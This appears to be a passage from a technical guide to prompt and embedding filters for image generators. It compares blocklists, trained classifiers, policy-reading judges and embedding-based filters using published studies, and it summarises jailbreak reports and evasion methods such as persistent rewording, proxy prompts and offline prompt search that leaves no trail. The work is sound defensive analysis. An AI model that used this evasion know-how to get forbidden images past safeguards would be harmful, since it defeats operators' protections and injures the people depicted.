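OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, cover all the company's products. They mostly ban uses, not subjects, so a filter builder couldn't label a test set from this text alone. Banned uses include non-consensual intimate content, attempts to infringe intellectual property, and the use of a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Because the intellectual property rule covers attempts to infringe, the child's request for a plumber probably complies even if the image shows Mario.

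OpenAI's earlier policy, for DALL·E 2, was blunter. *SurrogatePrompt* (Ba, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) summarises it as a ban on violent, adult and political content. Midjourney's guidelines at the time banned gore and adult content in both text and pictures, and the company took special care over inflammatory images of politicians and celebrities. Ba and colleagues write that Midjourney had probably begun with a list of banned words and then switched to a system that considers words in context, so that a politician's name became acceptable in some prompts.

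Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) quotes a passage from the terms of SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, that warns users more than it forbids. The company cautions that suggestive or coarse input may bring responses with sexual situations or violence. The same picture could therefore count as a filter failure at one service and as a possibility disclosed in the terms at another.

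Services differ on public figures too. OpenAI says its video generator Sora is designed to block depictions of living public figures who haven't consented, while NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that Google's Nano Banana Pro would depict them. Published comparisons of how "safe" two services are can easily reflect policy differences like this one instead of differences in their filters.

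### Who is typing

A threat model describes the people the filter has to deal with, what they can learn from the service and how often they can try. The attempt counts for the first two groups below are rough guesses, which an operator should replace with counts from its own logs.

| User | What they can observe | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Stumbles on an unsafe picture | The picture | One, perhaps a retry |
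| Rewords a refused request by hand | The refusal, any reason for it, and the fate of each new wording | A few to a few dozen |
| Searches by machine | The same, recorded over many prompts; or nothing at all, if the search runs on the attacker's own models | Thousands, or none before the finished prompt |

Some users get a forbidden picture without trying to. According to *Avatars Gone Wild*, Lensa, a selfie app built on Stable Diffusion, sometimes made sexualised portraits from plain photographs. Its users had only uploaded pictures and chosen a gender, so a prompt filter would have had no text to check. Each such user tries only once, but there are many of them. At OpenAI's 4 billion pictures a week, an accident rate of one in a million would mean 4,000 accidents a week.

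The casual rewriter tries again after a refusal. In the Guardian's test, Google's Gemini refused to remove the hijab, then did so after a change of wording. Persistence alone helps this user, because if each attempt has an independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5 per cent, that chance is 40 per cent after ten attempts and 92 per cent after fifty. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that catches one wording will often catch similar ones, but a filter that looks strong on single prompts can still be weak against a persistent user.

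These users are often confused about why a request was refused. In *Nano Banana Pro suddenly blocking non-NSFW ecommerce underwear images with IMAGE_SAFETY error*, a thread on Google's developer forum, an underwear seller reported that prompts for product photographs had stopped working. In another thread, *Nano Banana Pro*, a user blamed ordinary clothing words such as "swimwear". But the error message the seller quoted refers to the generated images, which suggests that the image checker stopped them, though neither user could be sure.

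Ba and colleagues assume the attacker is an ordinary subscriber who has no inside knowledge but can ask a chatbot for help. The chatbot makes it harder to distinguish rewording by hand from searching by machine. They cite an earlier automated search against DALL·E 2 that needed about 24 queries on average and succeeded 57 per cent of the time. Kharlapenko and colleagues allowed themselves far more, up to 2,500 pictures for the first stage of a run and 1,500 for the second.

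Sending many queries to the operator's model costs money and leaves a trail that the operator can monitor. An attacker who prepares prompts on public models leaves no trail until they submit the finished prompt, so limiting the number of requests does little to stop them. The filter has to catch that prompt the first time it appears.

### Passing the filter and getting the picture

Studies of evasion report two different rates, often under the same name. The bypass rate is the share of test prompts that pass the filter, regardless of the picture produced. The success rate is the share that pass every check and produce the forbidden picture. A harmless prompt about dolphins would count toward the bypass rate but not the success rate.

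In 2023 Ba and colleagues got 88 per cent of their prompts for one kind of violent political scene past Midjourney's filter, and 54.3 per cent for a gorier kind. Those are bypass rates. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, reached an average success rate of 29.2 or 33.3 per cent, depending on the automatic judge, over six test pipelines that they never queried while preparing their prompts. Three of those pipelines put the same filter, a small text classifier, in front of different versions of Stable Diffusion:

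| Generator behind the filter | Bypass rate | Success rate, first judge | Success rate, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 75.3% | 42.7% | 44.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 75.3% | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| SDXL | 75.3% | 18.7% | 30.0% |

The filter did equally badly in all three rows, but the generators differed in how often they drew the forbidden content once a prompt got past it. By the first judge's count, the oldest generator did so more than half the time and SDXL a quarter of the time. Quoting 75 per cent as the danger to users would therefore overstate it at least fourfold for SDXL by that count, while quoting 18.7 per cent as the filter's error rate would understate how often the filter fails.

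OpenAI's April system card is unusually helpful because it reports results for the prompt check and the image check separately. The standard version of Images 2.0 produced 3,112 pictures from prompts that OpenAI had designed to break its rules, and an automatic grader judged 685 of the pictures forbidden. The prompt check flagged the requests behind 529 of these and missed 156. The image check caught 129 of the 156, which left 27 that would have reached a user, or 0.9 per cent of all the pictures. In thinking mode, where a reasoning model works on the request first, the prompt check missed the requests behind 242 of 464 forbidden pictures, more than half, yet the share of all pictures that would have reached a user was similar, at about 0.8 per cent. OpenAI says this mode turns many bad requests into harmless pictures. The forbidden pictures that remain are probably those whose prompts look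 most innocent, which would explain why the prompt check missed so many.

### Reports from live services

In June 2026 the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British security start-up, had got ChatGPT to produce violent and sexually explicit pictures with a simple prompt. OpenAI said it had added safeguards, but Mindgard replied that the prompt still worked with small changes in wording, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026). A month later Mindgard told Axios that the technique also worked on Grok. When Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused, and Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both accounts can be true, since a successful demonstration doesn't show how often the prompt works.

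In the White Circle study, Kharlapenko and colleagues obtained forbidden pictures, confirmed by human reviewers, from up to 13 per cent of their prompts on DALL·E 3, Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. The study counts a prompt as successful if at least one of three pictures qualifies, so a rate of 13 per cent of prompts means that between 4.3 and 13 per cent of the pictures were forbidden. The paper describes successful violations on modern services as rare, but press coverage in October made them sound easier to achieve. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026), a summary of an Ars Technica report, said that the technique worked with relative consistency and that neither company had yet detailed its response.

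A 13 per cent success rate is still plenty for an automated search, since the second-stage budget of 1,500 pictures covers 500 prompts and 13 per cent of those is 65 successes. "Easily tricked" is therefore fair for an automated search, but misleading for a person who rewords a refused prompt twice and gives up.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on which model judges the pictures. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested judges on nudity from GPT-Image-2. InternVL2, which earlier studies had used as a judge, caught 95 per cent of the pictures that people called explicit, but only a third of the pictures it flagged were explicit. NudeNet, another common choice, was right 71 per cent of the time but caught only 24 per cent of the explicit pictures. When they rescored earlier attack methods with a judge they had calibrated against human labels, reported success rates of up to roughly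 30 per cent fell to near zero. In one run, the number of successful prompts fell from 55 out of 75 to 5.

This casts some doubt on the second judge in Li and colleagues' study, a classifier called Q16. In the White Circle tests, a version of Q16 was correct for only 27 per cent of the DALL·E 3 pictures it flagged for nudity. The doubt is limited because Q16 looks for offensive content in general, and Li and colleagues used it mostly on older, less guarded generators, where more of the flagged pictures may be explicit. Their success rates could be somewhat too high even if the direction of their results is right.

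Reports on live services also go out of date. Ba and colleagues told Midjourney about their findings in August 2023, and the company acknowledged them, so the 88 per cent figure applies to a filter from more than three years ago. Kharlapenko and colleagues note that services often patch prompts found by hand. They reproduced three older attacks on the open models they were built for, but all three scored zero on DALL·E 3. Services can change within weeks of a report, or without one, as the underwear seller found.

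Published results are also biased toward filter failures. Researchers and journalists have more reason to write up a forbidden picture than a series of refusals, and OpenAI's current policy bans "unsolicited safety testing", which discourages outsiders from measuring the service at all. An operator that wants to know how well its filter stops reworded prompts has to run its own test on the generator it uses.

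## Filters that read the words

The simplest prompt filters use only the text of the request, so an operator can put the same filter in front of any model. The three designs, from least to most compute, are a blocklist of forbidden terms, a classifier trained on labelled prompts, and a language model that judges each prompt against a written policy.

### Blocklists

A blocklist filter typically converts the prompt to lower case, strips the punctuation and looks up each word and short phrase in a list. This takes almost no time, and the filter can show the user which term caused a refusal.

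*T2I-RiskyPrompt* built a list of 1,082 terms for its 14 categories of risky content. Most categories have about 20 terms, but cartoon characters have 198, political figures 202 and company logos 440. Prompts about drugs or blood share a vocabulary, and in this benchmark a single keyword detected about 90 per cent of them. Prompts for characters have no such common words. An entry for Elsa does not catch a prompt for Pikachu, so the list needs at least one term for each character.

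Even a list of 198 terms has limited coverage. The terms are the names that appear in the benchmark's own character prompts, which GPT-4 wrote from pictures of 143 Disney characters and 60 Pokémon. Mario belongs to neither franchise, so a filter using a list made this way would probably allow a prompt that names him. The operator can add his name in a few seconds, but has to do the same for every other character the policy protects.

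Character names also overlap with ordinary words and place names. The benchmark's most frequent character terms include Piglet, Aurora, Alice and Abu, the monkey in *Aladdin*. A filter that matched them as whole words would refuse prompts for a piglet asleep in straw, the aurora over Iceland or the skyline of Abu Dhabi. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* ran its filters only on risky prompts, so it does not measure how often they block harmless ones.

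Proxy prompts such as "a video game plumber" are a bigger problem. The operator can't sensibly list "plumber" or "video game" by itself, since many people want pictures of either. The operator could list pairs of words instead, but 20 associated words per character make 190 pairs, or 37,620 for 198 characters. Most of those pairs would be harmless, and somebody would have to generate pictures to find the ones that aren't.

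### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from examples which prompts to flag, so it can catch wording that isn't on a blocklist. For the classifier described in *DiffGuard*, El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues (2024) assembled about 250,000 texts, 60 per cent of them harmless. The harmless ones were mostly picture captions and prompts written for DALL·E. The unsafe ones came from film-content warnings on IMDb, abusive Wikipedia comments, captions of explicit web pictures and the titles of gore videos.

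The classifier is a small language model with one extra layer that turns its reading of the prompt into a number z. A standard formula converts z into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, which for each prompt is:

- −0.6 × ln(score), if the label is "unsafe";
- −0.4 × ln(1 − score), if the label is "safe".

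The two weights offset the larger number of safe examples. An unsafe prompt scored 0.1 adds 1.38 to the penalty, while a safe prompt scored 0.9, an equally large error, adds 0.92.

These networks are small. DiffGuard comes in versions of 67, 82 and 125 million parameters, and training took between 40 and 90 minutes. On a test set of about 1,400 prompts, the 82-million-parameter version had a true positive rate of 93.9 per cent and a false positive rate of 4.5 per cent.

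But those rates depend heavily on formatting. On another set of 600 prompts, the same network flagged 52.2 per cent of the harmless ones and missed 2.1 per cent of the unsafe ones. When El Khader and colleagues converted the prompts to lower case and removed punctuation and numbers, it flagged no harmless prompts but missed 20.1 per cent of the unsafe ones. The network had evidently learned to associate surface features of the text with unsafe prompts. If an operator trains a classifier on tidy text, its error rates on users' prompts may differ greatly from those in its tests.

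A classifier of this kind also detects only the kinds of content labelled in its training data. DiffGuard's training data concerned sex, violence and abuse, so it was not trained to flag Mario. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained two somewhat larger classifiers, of 182 and 282 million parameters, on prompts that were also labelled for five protected characters, including Elsa and SpongeBob. The classifiers assigned the right character label, or correctly assigned none, to 96.1 and 97.2 per cent of prompts respectively. But they wrongly flagged 13.1 and 8.0 per cent of harmless prompts, counting all kinds of risk.

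The character result can't show whether the classifiers would catch proxy prompts, because the test contains hardly any. Every prompt that the classifiers had to catch names the character, and the test treats descriptions of lookalikes, such as a round blue robot animal without ears, as harmless. That seems fair for these prompts. When *InGuard* generated a picture from every prompt with five generators, no group of harmless prompts gave forbidden pictures more than 3.2 per cent of the time.

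An operator could train a classifier to detect proxy prompts by labelling each training prompt according to the picture the generator draws from it. "A video game plumber" would then be labelled unsafe because the pictures show Mario. Making these labels would be slow. *InGuard* reports generation times of about 5 to 28 seconds per picture on one graphics processor, so drawing a single picture for each of 250,000 prompts would take between two and twelve weeks on that processor. The labels would also apply only to that generator, so the operator would have to make new ones after replacing it.

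### The same prompts through both filters

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* put its keyword list and an off-the-shelf text classifier in front of Stable Diffusion 1.4. It generated two pictures from each prompt that passed and counted the prompt as a success if at least one picture was risky. The figures below are success rates, so a lower figure means a better filter.

| Category | Terms on the list | No filter | Keyword list | Text classifier |
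|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 21 | 97.6% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Borderline pornography | 20 | 92.3% | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| Weapons and conflict | 20 | 84.6% | 22.2% | 11.0% |
| Blood | 20 | 67.6% | 11.6% | 26.1% |
| Terrifying content | 20 | 85.2% | 22.1% | 27.6% |
| Other disturbing content | 20 | 78.9% | 29.4% | 39.3% |
| Drug crime | 20 | 74.1% | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| Illegal trade | 20 | 52.6% | 1.9% | 23.9% |
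| Theft and robbery | 20 | 72.7% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| Other illegal content | 34 | 64.1% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Logos | 440 | 73.7% | 2.3% | 62.7% |
| Cartoon characters | 198 | 82.6% | 3.0% | 58.8% |
| Political figures | 202 | 91.4% | 17.8% | 30.7% |
| Political metaphor | 27 | 88.6% | 18.9% | 17.0% |

The list cut the average success rate from 79.0 to 11.9 per cent. With the classifier, the average was 24.7 per cent, although the paper prints 17.0, which is the figure for the last category.

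The keyword list came from the test prompts themselves, so its results don't show that keyword lists beat classifiers. GPT-4o extracted the keywords, and the benchmark kept the most frequent ones, or every name in the case of characters, logos and politicians. The prompts were also unusually direct. GPT-4o had polished them with instructions to emphasise their category, and the instructions for character prompts required the character's name. The 3.0 per cent for cartoon characters therefore shows how well a list works when it contains every name and users always type one.

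The list did worst on "other disturbing content", a vague category that covers things like decay and infestation. People can describe these in many ways, and 20 words leave out most of them. For political figures, the supplement reports that the same list detected 99.8 per cent of prompts, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 17.8 per cent.

The classifier did worst on logos and characters, as expected of a filter trained to find offensive text. It still removed about 29 per cent of the successful character prompts, even though a request for Elsa in the snow isn't offensive. A classifier that flags prompts like that probably flags many harmless ones too. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026), an off-the-shelf text classifier set to flag only 5 per cent of harmless prompts catches between 11 and 46 per cent of unsafe ones, depending on the prompt collection.

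*T2I-RiskyPrompt* also tested two image checkers, which left average success rates of 66.2 and 51.0 per cent, and concluded that risks are generally easier to identify in prompts than in pictures. The test doesn't really support this, because neither image checker covers characters. Success rates in that category were 82.3 and 79.0 per cent, close to the rate with no checker. It would have been fairer to compare a list of the characters' names with an image checker built for the benchmark's 203 characters.

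Both text filters depend heavily on plain wording. On a sample of 700 prompts, the most effective automated rewriting raised the average success rate from 2 to 64 per cent against the list and from 19 to 52 per cent against the classifier.

### A judge with a written policy

A language-model judge takes the policy and the prompt as input and returns a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, that write out their reasoning before giving the verdict. A trained classifier instead learns the rules from labelled examples, so changing a rule requires new labels and another round of training. With a judge, the operator can extend protection from Mario to Luigi by adding one sentence to the policy.

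El Khader and colleagues tried something in between, a model of about 180 million parameters that estimates whether one text implies another. The filter pairs the prompt with a statement such as "this picture is violent" and flags it if the estimate is high enough. Without any training on their labelled prompts, it correctly classified 96 to 97 per cent of the set of 600, as good as their best trained version. But it suits proxy prompts poorly. "A video game plumber" doesn't imply Mario, because a video game could have a different plumber. The generator draws Mario because it associates the phrase with him, so a filter that correctly finds no implication would let the prompt through.

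A large language model acting as a judge can use the association. One that He and colleagues tested with a one-line policy had a true positive rate of 93.7 per cent on descriptions of protected characters. OpenAI's models take a lot of time and computing power, and classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform them.

Measurements of such judges on image prompts are scarce. The closest is OpenAI's April test of Images 2.0, which is informative because it counts only prompts that did produce a forbidden picture. The prompt check missed nearly a quarter of these in standard mode and more than half in thinking mode. The image check alone caught 87.3 per cent in standard mode and 76.9 per cent in thinking mode, and the prompt check added 8.8 and 10.6 percentage points. The system card describes both safety classifiers and a reasoning model that examines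 prompts, but it doesn't attribute the catches to either or give a false positive rate.

### The case for reading only text

A text filter has advantages over one that depends on the generator's internals. An operator can test it once, keep it when the generator changes, and use it in front of a closed model that is available only over the internet. El Khader and colleagues expect their filter to work for video generators too, since those also start from a prompt. In the comparison in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, the text classifier has the same scores with all five generators because it receives only the prompt.

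A text filter's decisions are also easier to explain, though this varies by design. A blocklist match identifies the exact term. A judge can output the rule and a reason, such as "this describes Mario without naming him". The operator can check that reason against the policy, though it may not be what produced the verdict. A classifier's decisions are the hardest of the three to explain, because a score of 0.93 doesn't show the user or the operator what was wrong.

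The best argument for a large judge is that its training text overlaps with what the generator learned. Fans, reviewers and shops have written about Mario's cap, moustache and overalls for decades, and a model trained on that text will connect those features with him even if nobody at the service listed him. The judge recognizes the most famous characters best, and generators also draw those characters most readily from a description.

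### Asking what the picture would show

How much of that knowledge a judge uses depends on what the operator asks. If the question is whether "a video game plumber" contains offensive or forbidden words, the correct answer is no. The operator could instead ask what picture a generator would probably draw and whether people would recognise a protected character in it. That question matches a policy written about pictures and should work better on proxy prompts.

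There is little direct evidence that asking a judge what a prompt depicts works better than asking whether its words are offensive. He et al. asked their judge, "Does the following description resemble any copyrighted character?", which is a question about what the words depict. The judge did well, but they didn't test a question about offensive words for comparison.

Indirect evidence comes from models that judge finished pictures. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* gave six of them either the definition of a risk category or a description of the specific thing to look for. The specific description raised the average accuracy of the smallest, a 3-billion-parameter model, from 71.0 to 91.8 per cent. Some of that gain is artificial, because the descriptions came from people who had already noted what was risky in pictures from the same prompt, and a model that judges prompts doesn't have that information.

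A specific question can also make a judge less accurate, as He and colleagues found. When they asked their picture judge, GPT-4V, about a named character instead of any copyrighted character, its agreement with the human majority fell from 82.5 to 69 per cent, and two other models also did worse. Naming a character may encourage the model to find it. This suggests asking a prompt judge "who would people recognise in this picture?" and comparing the answer with the list of protected characters, instead of asking "would this show Mario?"

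A judge can correctly recognise the character in a description and still be wrong about whether the image model will draw it. With Playground v2.5, descriptions of about 60 words produced only 21 of the 50 characters. The judge flagged about 187 of the 200 descriptions in its test. If those descriptions worked at the same rate, only about 79 of the flagged ones would have produced the character. Under a rule that forbids pictures of the characters, the other 108 or so refusals would be false alarms, but they count as successes in the test.

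### What the text doesn't reveal

To avoid those false alarms, the judge would need to know which descriptions produce Mario on this particular generator, and general knowledge about Mario doesn't include that. Generators differ in their training pictures, text encoders and later fine-tuning. If an operator fine-tunes its generator on children's drawings, and most of those captioned "my hero" show Mario, then "my hero" may produce Mario only on that service, which a judge couldn't predict from anything it had read.

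The operator can add such an association to the policy once somebody has noticed it in the generated images. The text filter therefore depends on a search through the generator's output, and it cannot catch prompts that use associations the search misses.

The other obstacle is the time and computing power that a judge needs. As generators use larger language models, a judge with comparable knowledge has to grow too, and a reasoning judge also has to read the policy and write out its reasoning for each request. If that took two seconds, it would lengthen the wait for a picture by about 40 per cent on the fastest generator that *InGuard* timed and by 7 per cent on the slowest. A service making 4 billion pictures a week, one per request, would need about 6,600 verdicts every second. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16 per cent of total computing power in some of its launches.

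The usual way to save computation is to run a small classifier on everything and send only suspicious content to the judge. OpenAI does this in areas such as biology and self-harm, and tunes its classifiers to miss little. The arrangement is weak against proxy prompts because they look innocent to a small classifier. If the classifier sends the judge 40 per cent of them and the judge catches 95 per cent of those, the two together catch 38 per cent, and even a perfect judge would catch only 40 per cent. OpenAI also sometimes runs its reasoning model in the background so that users don't have to wait. An image service that did the same could judge every prompt, but some users would receive the picture before the judge had finished.

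## Filters that read the generator's own encoding of the prompt

A language-model judge has to process every prompt from scratch, and it can't account for what a particular generator has learned. But the generator already runs a large text encoder on every prompt, and a filter can use the resulting embeddings as its input. The only extra computation is then the filter's own.

This kind of filter also uses the encoder's associations. If the encoder places "a video game plumber" close to "Mario", the filter can measure that closeness before generation starts. The encoder receives the prompt after any rewriting, so the filter also checks details that the rewriting added.

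### An unnamed character close to a named one

Suppose a user types "a video game plumber", which passes a blocklist that contains only Mario's name. Suppose also that an embedding consists of only two numbers, one for how strongly the text relates to video games and one for plumbing. Mario's embedding is (4, 3), and a second filter flags any prompt whose cosine similarity to it is above 0.9. All of these numbers are invented, as are those in the table. The similarity for an embedding of (3, 4) is:

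(4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

Each 5 is the length of one of the two embeddings, the square root of 4² + 3².

| Prompt | Embedding | Similarity to "Mario" | Blocklist | Embedding filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A video game plumber" | (3, 4) | 0.96 | passes | flags |
| "A plumber mending a sink" | (0, 5) | 0.60 | passes | passes |
| "A video game electrician" | (4, 1) | 0.92 | passes | flags |

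The embedding filter catches the proxy prompt and allows the ordinary plumber prompt, but it also flags the electrician prompt, for which the generator might draw somebody quite different. A threshold of 0.95 would fix this case, but no threshold would classify thousands of real prompts correctly, because similarity measures how related two texts are, not what the generator will draw.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which have a meaning as neat as "plumbing". The similarity also reflects everything else in the prompt, so a plumber mentioned briefly in a long description of a castle may barely affect it. In *Latent Guard* (2024), Liu, Khakzar and colleagues tested a plain comparison between the CLIP embeddings of prompts and those of 145 forbidden concepts. Half the prompts in each test set were harmless, so guessing would classify 50 per cent correctly. The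 comparison classified 67.2 per cent correctly when the unsafe prompts contained the concept's name, and 57.2 per cent when they contained a synonym.

### Latent Guard: a learned space and an editable list

Liu and colleagues built Latent Guard by training a small layer on top of the text encoder, leaving the encoder unchanged. The layer produces new embeddings in which a prompt is close to any concept it contains, whatever else is in the prompt.

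The language model Mixtral 8x7B wrote the training data. Given a forbidden concept, it wrote a prompt that included the concept, then rewrote the prompt to remove only that concept. If Mario were one of the concepts, a pair might be "Mario waves from a castle wall" and "a knight waves from a castle wall". The full collection has 723 harmful concepts and about 226,000 prompts. Liu and colleagues trained on 578 concepts, with about 32,500 pairs, and kept the other 145 for testing.

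The layer uses attention, a calculation that gives each token in the prompt a weight. For a concept that is a single token, the weight of token i is:

weight of token i = softmax(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here q is a list of d numbers that the layer computes from the concept, and kᵢ is a similar list that it computes from the token. The softmax function turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. With "Mario" as the concept, "plumber" might get a weight of 0.6 and "castle" almost none. The prompt's new embedding is a weighted sum over its tokens, so it differs for each concept on the list. The layer does this 16 times in parallel, with different learned settings, and combines the results.

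Training pulls each concept towards the prompt that contains it and pushes it away from the others. In its standard form, the penalty for this kind of training is:

penalty = −ln [ e^(s⁺/T) / (e^(s⁺/T) + Σ e^(s⁻/T)) ]

Here s⁺ is the concept's similarity to its own unsafe prompt, each s⁻ is its similarity to another prompt, and T is a constant. Liu and colleagues trained on 64 concepts at a time, so each concept had 127 prompts to move away from: 63 unsafe prompts about other concepts, 63 harmless prompts, and the harmless twin of its own prompt. When they left out all the harmless prompts, the filter became much worse at recognising synonyms. Its AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, fell from 0.914 to 0.607. Anyone building a similar filter for Mario should therefore include many harmless prompts about other plumbers.

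In use, the filter compares the prompt with every concept on the operator's list and flags the prompt if any concept is close enough. The operator can add a concept without retraining because the layer can compute an embedding for any text. The 145 held-out concepts test this because they were on the filter's list but not in its training data. The figures below are the shares of prompts each filter classified correctly.

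| Filter | Concept named | Synonym used | Concept disguised by an automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| Language model with 7 billion parameters | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

The keyword list is the best of the three when the prompt names the concept, but otherwise it is no better than guessing. Latent Guard's score drops by only about four points when the prompt uses a synonym. The language model is weaker than a modern judge, yet it still took 0.383 seconds per prompt. Excluding the text encoding, which the generator needs anyway, Latent Guard took about a millisecond to check a prompt against 578 concepts. The slowest set-up tested, with up to 3,000 concepts, took about 35 milliseconds. Latent Guard adds 1.3 million parameters and took half an hour to train on one graphics card.

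The filter still depends on someone listing the right concepts. On unsafe prompts from another study, it classified 79.4 per cent correctly with its full list of 578 concepts and 60.0 per cent with a random half. It is best understood as a blocklist in which each entry covers a wider range of wordings. It is uncertain how wide that range would be for a protected character, because Liu and colleagues tested harmful themes and did not report results for protected characters.

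Zhang and colleagues think comparing a prompt with one concept at a time is too crude. They also train a small network on frozen CLIP embeddings, but compare each prompt with whole sets of harmless and harmful concepts. This could help with the video game electrician, who might be close to Mario but closer to a set of ordinary game characters.

### GuardT2I: the embedding translated back into words

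Latent Guard can identify which listed concept is closest to a prompt, but not what else the encoder's embedding of the prompt represents. In *GuardT2I*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to translate the embedding back into a sentence, which a person or a simple program can check.

They started from a pretrained language model and gave each of its 24 layers an extra connection to the embedding. For training they sampled 10 million captions from LAION-COCO, a collection of 600 million captions for web images. The generator's text encoder turned each caption into an embedding e, and the language model had to write the caption out again from e, one token at a time. For a caption with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the penalty is:

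penalty = −Σ ln P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, e)

The sum runs over all the tokens, and the penalty is large when the model gives the caption's actual next token a low probability. This training needs no labels. Yang and colleagues left unsafe captions in the data because a translator trained only on harmless ones would not learn the words for forbidden subjects.

The filter then searches the translation for any of 25 forbidden words and uses an off-the-shelf language model to measure how similar the translation is to the original prompt. Low similarity counts against the prompt. An ordinary prompt is almost unchanged by translation. For example, the translation of a request for a white teddy bear in a birthday hat matched the original word for word, with a similarity of 1.00. A near-gibberish prompt that the encoder places close to something forbidden translates into a readable sentence that bears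 little resemblance to the original.

Yang and colleagues tested the filter on six collections of unsafe prompts, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the generator. Its average AUC was 0.968, compared with about 0.91 for OpenAI's moderation service. (The paper's text gives the average as 98.36 per cent, but that is the result for one of the six collections.) Despite the high AUC, when set to catch 95 per cent of the unsafe prompts, the filter also flagged an average of 19.3 per cent of the harmless ones, ranging from 0.35 to 41.7 per cent depending on the collection. With the false positive rate held at 5 per cent, 11.7 per cent of attempts still succeeded.

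The filter's accuracy comes almost entirely from the comparison with the original prompt. On four of the collections, the comparison alone had an average AUC of 0.946, the word list alone 0.597, and the two together 0.956. This makes the filter poorly suited to stopping proxy prompts written in plain language. The translator would probably return "a video game plumber" unchanged, which matches the original perfectly and contains no forbidden word. The training even discourages the translator from writing "Mario", because it rewards reproducing the caption and penalises adding what the caption implies.

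The results fit this explanation. The paper gives a success rate for only one human-written collection, in which users had mostly avoided explicit words. There, 26.4 per cent of attempts succeeded, compared with between 3.2 and 10.2 per cent on the four machine-made collections. GuardT2I seems better at catching prompts whose embedding does not match their words than prompts that use ordinary words to suggest explicit content without naming it.

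Yang and colleagues report two kinds of mistake by their filter. It allowed a prompt for a fake news picture of Donald Trump, and they suggest blocking such prompts by adding his name to the word list. It also wrongly flagged prompts with rare technical terms, because the translator couldn't reproduce the terms and the similarity fell. They consider these false alarms less harmful because the generator often can't draw such terms either, but users with a specialised vocabulary may disagree.

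The translator and the similarity model add 538 million parameters, about half as many as Stable Diffusion 1.5 has. Checking a prompt takes 0.059 seconds, while generating the picture takes 17.8 seconds on the same hardware. The filter can run at the same time as the generator and stop it if it flags the prompt, so users with harmless requests don't wait any longer.

### AEIOU: a direction for each attention head

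Latent Guard and GuardT2I both use the text encoder's final output. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *AEIOU* that a filter should use signals from before that final output. Each layer of the encoder has several attention heads, which collect different information from the tokens, and the layer then merges what they collect. One head may react strongly to violent wording, but after several rounds of merging, this signal can be hard to distinguish from the rest of the sentence.

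Wang and colleagues checked this with more than 35,000 prompts. The safe and unsafe prompts overlapped considerably in CLIP's final embeddings but were clearly separate in the outputs of some heads. Different heads separated different kinds of content.

AEIOU looks for one direction in the output of each head that best separates the groups. It uses linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method:

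u = S⁻¹ (m_unsafe − m_safe)

Here m_unsafe and m_safe are the head's average outputs for the two groups, and S describes how much the outputs vary within each group. Multiplying by the inverse of S reduces the influence of features that vary a lot among prompts of the same kind. For a new prompt with output c, the head's score is how far c extends along that direction:

score = (c · u) / |u|

The filter averages the scores of all the heads and flags the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold. An encoder with 12 layers of 12 heads would produce 144 scores. AEIOU takes c from the last token only. In CLIP, each token's output depends on the tokens before it, so only the last token's output reflects the whole prompt.

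The method needs little data. Wang and colleagues trained on 2,000 randomly chosen prompts and tested on the rest. With the CLIP encoder used in early Stable Diffusion models, the true positive rate was 98.3 per cent and the false positive rate 0.85 per cent. With the much larger T5 encoder, the rates were 97.3 and 1.02 per cent. Training on ten prompts, half of them unsafe, gave a true positive rate of 91.7 per cent and a false positive rate of 2.8 per cent. A check takes 0.64 milliseconds with CLIP and 6.71 with T5.

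These figures probably overstate how well the filter works. The researchers took all the harmless prompts from the captions in MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and removed any with sensitive words. Most of the unsafe prompts came from elsewhere, including 4,703 from a website where people share prompts for image generators. Such prompts often name artists, lighting and camera settings, which plain photo captions don't. A filter could therefore score well partly by distinguishing the two writing styles, which could also explain the good result from ten examples. A fairer test would include harmless prompts from the same website.

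Which layers work best depends on the encoder. The middle layers separated the groups best in CLIP, similar to the earlier finding that CLIP's signal for negation is clearest in its middle layers. In T5, the later layers did better. An operator who changes the encoder therefore has to find new directions, but this method only requires running a few hundred or thousand labelled prompts through the new encoder.

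AEIOU can also show which words caused a refusal by measuring how much each token contributed to the score, so a service can give the user a specific explanation without keeping a list of forbidden words. When Wang and colleagues removed the words it identified from 100 unsafe prompts, the number that produced an unsafe picture fell from 87 to 5.

To block Mario, an operator could collect prompts that produce him and similar prompts that don't, then use the two groups to compute a direction for each head. Wang and colleagues did something similar for seven kinds of harm, such as violence and hate, and took the highest of the seven scores. They leave other concepts to future work, so their study doesn't show whether the directions for a single character would be as clear.

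### InGuard's prompt classifier: one average, three grades

*InGuard*, from the Chinese company Alibaba, takes almost the opposite approach to AEIOU. Its prompt classifier uses the encoder's final output and begins by averaging it:

average = Σ mᵢeᵢ / Σ mᵢ

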